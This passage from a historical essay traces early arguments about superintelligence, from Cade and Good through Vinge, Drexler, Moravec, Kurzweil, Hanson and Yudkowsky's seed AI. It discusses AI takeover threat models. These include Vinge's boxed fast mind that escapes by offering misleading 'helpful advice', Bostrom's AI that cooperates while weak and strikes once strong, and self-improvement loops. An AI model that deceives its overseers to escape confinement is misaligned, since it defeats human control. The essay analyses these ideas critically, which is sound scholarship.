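Cade expected some state to accept the second option, because a nation led by "a superior, unemotional intelligence" would quickly dominate the world. Other states would have to install their own "mechanical ministers" or submit to countries that had. Eventually the whole Earth would come under "a single supreme central authority", which Muehlhauser identifies with Bostrom's later idea of a singleton.

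The first part of this argument is strong. Every state might prefer a world without such machines and still build one for fear that another state would. Because the governments' fear is enough to drive this, the argument does not require a machine that wants power or rewrites itself. It therefore supports the claims about a single winner and its control over everyone else, but gives little support to those about agency, coherent goals or self-improvement.

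Cade's step from several states with mechanical ministers to a single authority is much weaker. If rivals adopt comparable machines at about the same time, they may hold each other in check. The United States and the Soviet Union had both had nuclear weapons for seventeen years when Cade wrote, and neither had conquered the other. Cade's conclusion requires either that one state gain a large lead or that the machines combine, as they do in *Colossus*.

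### Did researchers take the idea from fiction?

In the 1965 paper, immediately after the sentence about the last invention, Good wrote that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that it was "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". The remark does not show that he got the idea from fiction, and he told Banks that the perceptron and Hebb's book had prompted the paper.

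In Good's best-documented contact with film, the storytellers took ideas from researchers. The BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces a memo that the director sent a colleague on 22 September 1965, while he was preparing *2001*. Kubrick wanted someone to advise on dialogue and jargon for the computer scenes, and asked whether IBM could lend a forward-looking person. Good became one of the film's advisers, and a photograph in Banks shows him at the studios near London during the production.

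How much of HAL is Good's work is unclear. An essay on Longterm Wiki says that HAL was Good's creation and that Kubrick and his co-writer Arthur C. Clarke probably had little to do with it. History Hit's *The Legacy of Hal 9000* instead credits HAL's design and behaviour to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, another adviser. Audiences learned from the film to picture a calm, capable computer that turns on the people in its care, but they did not learn Good's main argument, because HAL never designs a better machine. According to Michigan Public (2023), HAL made an impression on the public where scientists had not.

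Fiction had a more direct influence on Vinge, who also wrote it himself. Nine of the thirty sources listed in Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, are novels or stories, two of them his own. None is about any of the seven machines above. The closest is *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén. Vinge takes the idea that the world might change within hours from Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a story about intelligent cells. He cites Frank Herbert's *Dune* for its law against machines that resemble the human mind, and argues that such a law would only ensure that someone else built them first.

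Vinge also suggests that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the effect of superhuman intelligence on their work. When they tried to write specific stories about what technology would do, they found they could no longer see past a point in the near future. This is good evidence that writing fiction helped shape his thinking, but most of the fiction he drew on was not about a central computer.

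The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) argues in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* that science fiction helped to motivate Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's scenario an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong, and Wilks finds it hard not to see HAL behind this. He concedes that Bostrom mentions no science fiction there, so the case rests on a resemblance, which is loose because HAL does not wait to become stronger. Wilks's better objections do not concern fiction. For example, he asks why several superintelligences would not cooperate, and why one of them would keep its goals fixed when people change theirs.

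In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) describes how science fiction and science influence each other. Science fiction has inspired several generations of scientists and engineers, he writes, and some universities have used it to teach computer science. He warns that fiction can make certain concepts attractive "instead of alternative ideas", whether or not those concepts are valid. This is close to the charge that the single-agent picture steered research, but Grba's evidence concerns science fiction as a whole and does not show that researchers chose to study a lone agent because of stories about one.

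Yudkowsky had already warned against reasoning from stories in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that people bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI as though the films recorded real events. A forecaster has to spread probability over many possible futures, but a storyteller picks one that makes a good story and fills it with detail. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from Bostrom, that a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no heroes, would not be much fun to watch, even if such an event were likely.

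The essay rebuts the claim that Yudkowsky treated films as evidence. It is a weaker rebuttal of Grba's argument, and partly supports it. Yudkowsky points out that people who start from a film and correct its mistakes usually end up too close to the film. Writers on AI risk could make the same error without citing a story. For example, someone might reject Skynet's hatred of humans and its robot soldiers but never question the assumption that there would be only one such machine.

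A shared image is therefore weak evidence that anyone borrowed an argument. Stronger evidence would be a close match between the steps of the story and those of the argument, and some sign that the later author knew the story. The steps in Ryan's novel match the argument very closely. But Muehlhauser found the match in 2012 by describing the plot in terms that Bostrom had coined after the novel appeared. This shows that Ryan had the ideas early, not that anyone learned them from him.

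A reader commenting on the timeline suggested adding *The Terminator*, because it was what most people thought of when they thought of AI risk. Muehlhauser answered that he had left it out because he could think of no important new idea in it. His choice is reasonable for a history of arguments. The reader's point is more relevant to what researchers and the public paid attention to, since a film can spread an image to millions of people without adding to the argument.

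## Vernor Vinge's several routes to the singularity, 1983 to 1993

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and published the idea in a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity* quotes the piece's main claim: "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Vinge compared the result to the centre of a black hole, because the world would then pass beyond human understanding.

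The robotics researcher Hans Moravec objected almost at once. Vinge (2012) recalled in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* that Moravec told him a person who improved their own mind in step with the hardware would find the change smooth and could follow all of it. Moravec intended to do this himself. On this view, the singularity is incomprehensible only to those who stay as they are, so it matters a great deal whether the greater intelligences are machines or improved people.

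### Four routes

Vinge set out the argument at length at a NASA symposium in March 1993, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. There Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

1. Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users.
3. Links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
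4. Biological improvements to the human intellect.

Of Vinge's routes, only the one in which a computer becomes superhumanly intelligent leads to something like Good's ultraintelligent machine. In the network and interface routes, people are part of the superhuman intelligence, and in the biological route, the superhuman intelligence is a person.

Vinge was confident that the singularity would happen partly because there were several routes to it. If each of the four routes independently had a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 76 per cent. But the routes are not independent. Vinge noted that the first three relied largely on better computer hardware, and added in a later reprint that the fourth, biology, did too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four would be set back.

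The forecast also rested on hardware. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for three decades, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The main uncertainty was how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

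If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold shortfall takes about 15 years to close, which would put parity around 2008. A shortfall of ten billion times takes about 50 years, which would put parity in the 2040s, well outside Vinge's range. Vinge thought that in the second case the singularity might never come, because people would fail to automate the design work that better hardware required. Vinge (2010) nevertheless kept the original dates.

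### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge observed in 1993 that people who spoke of creating superhuman beings were "usually imagining an AI project". He called the alternative intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely easier because it adds to a mind that already works, instead of requiring researchers to find out what a mind is and then build all of it. Vinge thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

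Some of his proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, to encourage research on what the two could do together. He also wanted software that made a group of people more effective than its members, for instance by separating each member's expertise from their ego, and suggested treating such a group as a "combination organism". His most ambitious proposal was to experiment on animal embryos. An adult brain would be hard to connect to a computer at high speed, but a brain that grew up connected to one might learn to use it.

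The chess tournaments did come about, as Vinge told his audience in 2012. They also illustrate a limit of the argument, since a mixed team has an advantage over a computer only while the human contributes something the computer lacks. Starting from a working mind makes the first steps easier, but it does not show how far the route leads, and Vinge himself later had doubts. In 2010 he wrote that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. Networks could only draw on a few billion people, while the machines had much more room to grow.

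Vinge had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove safer than AI, but by the end of the 1993 essay he was no longer sure. He wrote that amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He also suggested that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, whereas a being designed from nothing might be gentler. This reverses a common assumption in writing on AI risk, that a mind with human origins would be less dangerous than one without them. Vinge offered this only as a possibility and gave no reason to expect that designers would produce a gentle machine.

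### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two ways of exceeding human intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind, which he found hard to describe except by analogy. A dog's mind that ran at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight unless someone rewired it.

Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak form, but that the strong form was the better guide to what would follow the singularity. He wrote that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind", a phrase from Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind consists of many simpler parts working together. Some of its parts might be about as intelligent as a person. Vinge did not find this entirely comforting, because such a part might exist only to do one job, with a dedication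 that would put a human in a mental hospital.

These minds would exchange information at many speeds, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Vinge speculated that the boundary between self and others might come to depend on how much information passes between them, so that two minds with a fast enough connection would in effect be one.

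Minds that routinely merge and split fit badly with the single-agent picture. Their number may change from hour to hour, which makes the claim that only one system matters hard to apply. The claim about coherent goals also becomes doubtful, because a part that splits off may pursue something else, and nothing in the essay guarantees that the parts will agree when they merge again. Vinge thought that even the ordinary ideas of good and evil depended on "isolated, immutable minds" with slow links between them. The single-agent picture assumes a mind of this kind, since its machine keeps one set of goals while it takes over the world.

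The conflict can be resolved, since a society whose parts share goals and act together still counts as one agent, but Vinge did not say that the parts would do so. In the 1998 collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, one contributor hoped for a "free-market Society of Mind" with many different goals and feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", either of which could develop from the beings Vinge described.

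Later writers nevertheless cite the essay as a source for the more familiar story. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues begin *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Good's machines that make themselves smarter, and cite Vinge for "the Singularity" as another name for this process. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists Vinge alongside Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom as sources for an intelligence explosion through self-improvement. Evans and colleagues cite the essay at the start of their argument against a singularity in one giant mind. Their alternative, in which agents copy themselves, divide up a task and then recombine, is close to Vinge's strong superhumanity.

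### Control and competition

These writers had some reason to cite Vinge this way, because other parts of the essay support the single-agent picture. Vinge did not share Good's hope of a docile machine. He wrote that such a machine would no more be a tool for humans than humans are tools for rabbits, and that neither of the obvious ways to control it would work.

Drexler had proposed physically confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge argued against this by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, he argued, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" to offer that happened to lead to freedom. At that ratio, the masters would have about five minutes to see through a plan the prisoner had spent ten years preparing.

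The story assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, so it applies to an agent with aims of its own rather than to every fast or capable program. Speed also has drawbacks. If the masters take one minute to answer a question, the prisoner experiences a wait of almost two years. The philosopher Max More argued similarly in the 1998 collection that a superfast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Patience might be enough for an escape by persuasion, but after escaping, the mind would still have to work at the pace of the outside world.

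The other way to make the machine safe was to build rules into its mind, as in Asimov's stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous version. That depends on the rule, because a rule that forbids most actions would put a machine at a disadvantage, but one that makes it more reliable might help it to sell.

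Vinge also argued from competition that outlawing such machines would only ensure that someone else got them. He concluded that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and fears it. Cade had argued from rivalry between states, but Vinge extended the argument to companies and even artists. It is a good argument against a ban that some countries ignore. Vinge did not consider a ban that all the main competitors can enforce on each other, and his argument is weaker against that.

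Like Cade's argument, this one explains why nobody stops but not why one competitor would finish far ahead. Vinge also recalled a rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He attributed it to Good but could not find the source. The rule is useful in a world with many levels of intelligence, where almost everyone has both inferiors and superiors, but a single ruler with no superior would have less reason to follow it.

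### The list in 2005 and afterwards

In an April 2005 talk, Vinge (2005) advised software specialists not to accept "a single grand projection" but to plan for several credible scenarios, only one of which was the singularity.

That September, at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) presented the routes in a new order. AI still came first and the internet second. A new scenario, in which tiny networked computers spread through ordinary objects, came third. Intelligence amplification came last and now covered both the interface and biological routes. Vinge still defended it because thousands of researchers were already working on it and because it might let people keep up with events and retain some control as the singularity approached.

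In the same talk, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which might come as the climax of an arms race or as a side effect of "some random, innocent experiment". In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he described researchers whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on how fast malicious programs such as the Slammer worm had spread. This scenario is the closest his writing on the singularity comes to the story of one machine that escapes.

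But Vinge did not settle on that story. In 2010 he compared what was coming to the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared, and asked whether "first-movers" might prevent a similar variety of minds. By 2012 he thought there was a good chance that the first mover would be humanity together with the internet, which could then guide the other developments safely. The route that scared him most at that point was the network of tiny computers, because he feared that a world full of them would be about as stable as the financial markets.

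### Why the machine route survived

Bostrom discussed several of the same routes in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, he thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence because implants carry serious health risks, eyes and ears are already hard to improve on for getting information into the brain, and the brain would probably remain a bottleneck. He took biological enhancement and networks more seriously, but the guide reports that most routes probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end. Yudkowsky had reached a similar view by 1998, when he treated enhanced humans as a slow first stage that would end once they wrote a self-improving AI. A writer who accepts this view has a good reason to concentrate on machines without believing that the other routes will fail.

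Vinge's own summaries may also have contributed. In a 1995 interview quoted by Elon University, he called his vision "very narrow": if people ever make machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human will soon follow, and that will end the human era. This version leaves out networks, interfaces and biology. Nielsen's contribution to the 1998 collection opens with the same words and then discusses only AI. In the same collection, More reminded readers that a superhuman computer was just one of Vinge's possibilities. The writer Stewart Brand, in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, likewise summarised a 2007 talk by Vinge as a forecast of a transformation driven by AIs.

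How much these short versions changed what people studied is open to interpretation. Nielsen's example shows that one of them could set the terms of a discussion, but not that a longer quotation would have led researchers elsewhere. The other routes may instead have faded from the literature on risk because hopeful and worried writers had different interests. In 2010 Vinge remarked that enthusiasts for the singularity had spent twenty years on human-centred possibilities, such as amplification and uploading minds to computers, and that many found amplification "a safe and comforting path". If people who were worried wrote mostly about machines, these routes would have faded from the risk literature while remaining popular elsewhere. The label "AI risk" would have strengthened the effect, since a paper on the dangers of enhanced humans would not usually count as part of the field.

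Some of the alternatives survived in later work. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) still lists several paths, including the "awakening of the Internet", and assumes a society of interacting agents that build their own successors. Amplification has also returned, now as a proposed response to AI risk. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues that making humans more intelligent would probably reduce existential risk, and notes that Yudkowsky suggests it as a main way out of that risk, if people can first delay advanced AI. Vinge's worry about amplifying creatures that evolved to compete also applies to this plan.

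## Other forecasts: Moravec, Drexler, Kurzweil and Hanson, 1986 to 2016

Vinge was one of several writers who expected machines to transform the world within a lifetime. Drexler, Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson also made forecasts detailed enough to compare with the single-agent picture. They disagreed about what would drive the change, who would hold power and what could go wrong. But all four expected many artificial minds, and none expected a single machine to take over.

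### Drexler's automated engineers

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom. Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers. The book covers AI because someone has to design what the assemblers make. He distinguished technical AI, which solves engineering problems, from social AI, which can pass for a person in conversation. Technical AI would do more to speed up progress and would need no personality or ambitions.

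Assemblers could also build faster computers. Drexler thought an artificial mind made of such parts might run about a million times as fast as a human brain and so do a year of design work in half a minute. Faster computers would speed up the design of still faster ones. This resembles Good's feedback loop, except that it runs through a whole industry of laboratories, design programs and factories under human direction.

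Drexler feared that self-replicating assemblers might escape and consume living things, a scenario known as "grey goo". He also feared that a government might use assemblers and AI to overpower other countries, and might discard its own citizens once machines could do their work. Much therefore depended on whoever developed assemblers first, probably a government or an alliance, which he called the "leading force". It would have to confine early experiments to sealed laboratories and use its lead to build defences against dangerous replicators.

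A later essay, *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, shows how hard that second task is. Replicators that had already spread thinly through living matter could destroy it very quickly, because the destruction would not have to spread from place to place. Defenders would therefore have to detect them at very low concentrations. The essay acknowledges that Drexler and others had described safeguards against accidental release, but argues that these do not remove the threat.

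The leading force nearly fits the last two claims of the single-agent picture, since no rival could restrain it and it might decide what happened to everyone else. But it consists of people with tools, so safety depends heavily on who those people are, and also on whether they can stay in charge. Someone who receives a year's worth of engineering every half-minute cannot inspect it without help from other machines, which they then have to trust as well. Drexler's later model of AI as a collection of services addresses this problem.

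### Moravec's competing robots

Moravec reviewed Drexler's book for *Technology Review* in October 1986 and published his own, *Mind Children*, in 1988. *Mind Children* describes a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec argued that culture has until now needed human bodies to carry it, but that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people.

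In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) gave this process a timetable based on computing power. By comparing the human retina with computer vision programs, he estimated that matching the retina would take a billion calculations per second, and matching the whole brain ten trillion. In perception and movement, the average computer of 1991 fell short of a person by a factor of about a million. Since computing had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, the gap would take about forty years to close.

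Moravec expected robots to follow roughly the same path as animal evolution. The first generation, from about 2000, would have the brainpower of a reptile and follow fixed programs. The second would learn from experience. For example, a robot that kept banging its elbow while chopping beef would receive a signal that worked like pain, and would gradually switch to its other hand. The third would rehearse tasks in a simulated world, and the fourth, in the 2030s, would reason. Moravec was describing a population of different minds, because each learning robot would adapt to its own surroundings and develop "a distinct character".

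Companies would hold the power in this world. *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's profile of Moravec based on interviews with him, describes how they would automate their assembly lines first and their management last. By about 2040, robots could do every job at least as well as people. Governments would tax the robot-run companies and pay everyone a pension from birth. Laws built into the companies' programs would make them pay these taxes and suppress any company that went rogue. The laws would also break up any company that grew dangerously large.

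Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the arrangement seemed unstable. Moravec agreed. In his example, a company moves its research into space, where energy and materials are plentiful, and then goes bankrupt. Its robots carry on without an owner, as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". They compete for matter and sunlight, and the most efficient multiply. People lose control because the company fails and nobody is left to supervise its robots, even if no robot deceives its makers or plans to conquer the world.

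Moravec still thought humanity should go ahead. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a passage from his 1988 book in which he admitted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but argued that "we have very little choice" if human culture is to survive. He reasoned that a deadly virus or a large asteroid will arrive sooner or later, and that a larger and more capable culture has a better chance of coping. Good's 1965 paper had also linked survival to building the machine, but Good meant the survival of people. Moravec's argument works only for someone who counts the machines as humanity's descendants, because the culture that survives may have no people in it.

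Moravec called these machines "the children of our minds". In his forecast, people who wanted to join them could have a robot surgeon replace their brains, layer by layer, with a computer simulation. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, according to Platt, considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The two men disagreed mostly about whether the outcome would be a loss, so a reader could accept every step of Moravec's forecast and still share Weizenbaum's horror.

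### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil shared Moravec's confidence that hardware would keep improving but expected people to change along with the machines. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps create the next. He predicted that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. He dated the singularity to 2045 and expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

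Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain, about ten thousand trillion calculations per second, was a thousand times higher than Moravec's. At Moravec's rate of improvement, that difference delays the date by only twenty years. But hardware forecasts don't predict what people can do with the hardware. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson pointed out that computers had been doubling in power for their cost every couple of years, yet someone using a word processor hardly noticed. He also found little sign in the economic data that growth had been speeding up in recent decades.

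Kurzweil predicted that microscopic robots in the brain would connect people to artificial intelligence, and that the boundary between the two would gradually disappear, making it hard to count separate minds. Vinge had listed such links as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence, but Kurzweil treated them as the expected outcome. He expected power to stay widely spread because AI would come from many separate projects and people would adopt it step by step through the market.

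He did not think this was safe. He discussed engineered viruses and runaway replicators at length, and he thought no purely technical measure could guarantee protection from a hostile AI more intelligent than its makers. His main hope was that AI would reflect human values because it would be part of the people who held them. But by his own estimates, the artificial part of a person's mind would become millions of times more powerful than the biological part, so the person's original values may have little influence on what the combination does. The merger also would not stop people from using their greater abilities to fight one another.

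### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson began with economic history and made no assumption about how intelligent machines would become. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he used 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He found that three periods, or "modes", of exponential growth fitted them well. Output doubled at regular intervals within each mode, and each mode was much faster than the one before. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier mode.

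| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | about 16 (in brain size) |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The figure for industry looks too low, because world output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He attributed the difference to a slow transition that was still under way. His formula for total output is (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where *x* is what the old mode would produce alone and *y* is what the new one would. When *a* is 1, the two add up. A larger *a* makes the switch more abrupt, and an *a* close to 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry,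 which also made farms more productive.

The forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. If growth speeds up by the same factor as it did between foraging and farming, about 246, the economy's doubling time will fall from industry's 6.3 years to 1.3 weeks. If it speeds up by the same factor as it did between farming and industry, the doubling time will fall to 2.3 weeks. At that rate, the economy would grow more than six-million-fold in a year.

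Hanson estimated when this might happen by comparing the number of doublings in each mode. Industry has already doubled output more times than foraging or farming did, so by this measure the next mode is overdue. If industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the next mode arrives in 2072. Another way of counting gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

Hanson tested the method by fitting it to only the data up to 1900. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition forty years too late and predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. He concluded that the method was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

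Even the growth rates depend on the choice of curve. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, in which industry doubles output every 15 years, and its forecasts for the next mode range from about three weeks to four years. This fit was only slightly worse than the one he preferred. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), which announced the idea, gave a range of one month to four years, while the final abstract gives a doubling time "measured in days". Two or three past transitions are too few to settle how fast the next mode would grow.

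Growth since then has been slower than his preferred fit implies. In that fit, the old and new modes contribute equally in 2020, and output is then growing fast enough to double in about twelve and a half years. According to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Differences in how the two authors measure output may explain part of the gap.

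Roodman also reads the history differently, as growth that has sped up as the economy has become larger, which does not require a few separate modes. This affects forecasts because continuous acceleration gives earlier warning than a sudden change of mode. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant who had built a mathematical model of this history wrote that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may offer no more insight than verbal debate.

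### An economy of copied minds

The growth figures are totals for the whole world, so they would be the same whether one machine or a billion produced the output. Hanson expected no single winner because of a separate economic argument. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he argued that most innovation consists of small gains made by the people who build and use things, so an economy with millions of interacting parts usually improves smoothly. A breakthrough in one small sector could not make the whole economy grow a hundred times faster, but cheap artificial labour could, because wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

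Hanson thought the most likely source of such labour within a century was whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell responds to signals, and run the result on a computer. If the models were accurate, the program would behave like the person scanned. The cost of an emulation might fall from billions of dollars for the first to thousands for the millionth.

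Hanson compared human work to land above a rising sea of machine work. So far machines have taken over a few jobs on the low ground and often made the remaining work more valuable, just as mass production of cars raised the pay of car designers. Brain emulations would flood a wide plateau all at once, because they could do nearly everything a person can. Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Companies could copy a trained worker far faster than people can raise and educate a child, the cost of workers would fall as fast as the cost of computers, and heavier use of computers would make them improve faster still. This would happen even if the emulations never became more intelligent than people or redesigned themselves.

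Hanson worked out this world at length in *The Age of Em* (2016). Its economy doubles about once a month. The typical emulation, or "em", thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, and most ems are copied from a group of fewer than a thousand people. Because copying is cheap, competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of keeping an em running. Copies of the same original form a clan, and clans may do business or take part in politics as units. A large clan whose members share goals and act together is the closest equivalent in Hanson's world to the single superintelligent agent, but it has many rivals.

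Hanson thought the main danger for ordinary people was poverty. If machines took over every job, wages would fall below what people need to live on, and only those who owned land, shares or other property would benefit from the boom. But he thought even a small share of the new wealth would support a person comfortably. He also thought a war of extermination between humans and robots was unlikely. He wrote that wars usually break out between separate nations or ethnic groups, while tall and short people trade and marry without fearing one another. Humans and robots would be in a similar position to tall and short people if the robots were well integrated into the economy.

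The comparison is weak because tall and short people depend on each other's work, whereas retired humans would own much of the wealth in an economy that no longer needed them. Their safety would depend on the ems continuing to respect old property rights for what a fast em would experience as thousands of years. Hanson could answer that the ems would rely on the same property rights among themselves, and would risk their own security by breaking them. That incentive is real, but a coalition of ems might find a way to exclude humans without threatening its own members.

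Fast growth could also undermine the claim that nobody wins outright. If one company or country starts doubling its output every month while its rivals stand still, it will be 64 times its original size after six months. At today's growth rates, a six-month head start would put it only a few per cent ahead. The outcome then depends on how quickly trade, imitation and theft spread the new methods, and Hanson defended his view on this at length in his debate with Yudkowsky.

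### Drastic change without a dominant machine

The four forecasts include most of what makes the single-agent picture alarming. Drexler and Kurzweil argued for artificial minds far beyond human ability, Hanson for an economy that transforms itself within a few years, and Moravec for the replacement of humanity. They based these conclusions on automated design, cheaper computing, workers who can be copied, and competition between firms. None of these arguments is a reason to believe that a single system with fixed goals will end up in control.

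Writers who did believe it therefore needed further arguments to show that one project could pull ahead faster than its methods would spread to others, and that the resulting machine would pursue lasting goals of its own. Parts of these forecasts could help them, since Drexler already expected one force to lead and Hanson's monthly doublings would magnify any lead that lasted.

People who wanted to reduce the danger would also work on different problems depending on which forecast they believed. A reader of Drexler would study defences against replicators and the conduct of whichever government was ahead, while a reader of Hanson would study who owned what when wages collapsed. Moravec told Platt that designing the machines and the corporate laws to control them would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He expected it to occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

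## Yudkowsky's self-improving AI, 1996 to 2008

Unlike the other forecasters, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that one project could pull far ahead of the rest and that its machine would keep pursuing a goal of its own. He became worried only later. In 1996, aged 17, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He argued for it on the mailing list of the extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits.

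### Superintelligence as a moral authority

Yudkowsky recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a message to the list, that when he read Vinge's *True Names* he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading it, he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In his announcement of the essay, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

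He explained his reasoning two weeks later in *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He argued that most goals are steps towards other goals, as when someone crosses a room only to get a tissue. A mind that questioned all its goals would eventually look for one that needed no further justification. Yudkowsky had not found such a goal, so his provisional aim was to create minds that could. He expected these "Powers" to reason as he did and to let the goal they found override any their makers had built in. "The Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off," he concluded. He opposed built-in rules like Asimov's because they might backfire.

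The argument has two gaps. A mind could discover a moral truth without caring about it, and that truth might not favour humans. Yudkowsky partly accepted the second possibility. He wrote that if human lives had no objective meaning, then ethically speaking he did not care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky admitted that he had predicted ethical Powers without "the faintest idea" of what "ethical" meant. He still gave an 85 per cent chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, rational goals were certain to displace arbitrary ones. He thought it only "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence would keep arbitrary goals programmed into it by humans, and warned that trying to make one do so was incredibly dangerous. At this stage he rejected the idea, central to the single-agent picture, that the machine's original goals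 would last. He also usually wrote about Powers in the plural.

### How a seed AI improves itself

*Singularity Analysis* already relied on the idea of a "seed AI", which *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes as a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself. It works in a loop:

1. The program reads its own code, along with an explanation of what each part is for.
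2. It finds a change that would make some part work better.
3. It installs the change.
4. It uses the improved ability to find the next change, which may be one it could not have found before.

In Good's version, each machine designs a separate successor, which might need new hardware. A seed AI modifies its own program, so it does not have to wait for hardware to be built, and each improvement benefits the system that made it.

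Yudkowsky considered Eurisko the best existing example of a self-improving AI. The program, written by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, discovered and revised its own rules of thumb. It produced promising results in game-playing and circuit design, but it could not program itself to work in new fields. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck at a similar point until it understood its overall design well enough to write new abilities.

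Yudkowsky explained self-improvement in terms of computing power, efficiency and intelligence. Computing power stays roughly fixed in the short term. A more intelligent program can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. The program stalls if the gains shrink quickly, but if each gain leads to another at least as large, it passes what he called the "Transcend Point" and keeps improving.

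Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in intelligence partly because the first seed AI might use its hardware inefficiently. In his example, it needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it then becomes as efficient as a brain, its old abilities will take up only 1 per cent of its hardware, and it can use the other 99 per cent to become more intelligent.

Yudkowsky was answering Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead immediately to something far more intelligent. Yudkowsky first strengthened More's case by noting that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might indicate a natural ceiling. He then replied that people do not wire their own brains. The human plateau is where evolution stopped, and a program that can redesign itself might stop somewhere else. This is a good reason not to expect a halt at exactly the human level, but it is no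 evidence that each improvement would be large enough to keep the process going. Yudkowsky repeatedly conceded that More could be right, and subtitled the essay "A Series of Educated Guesses".

### From an industry to one project

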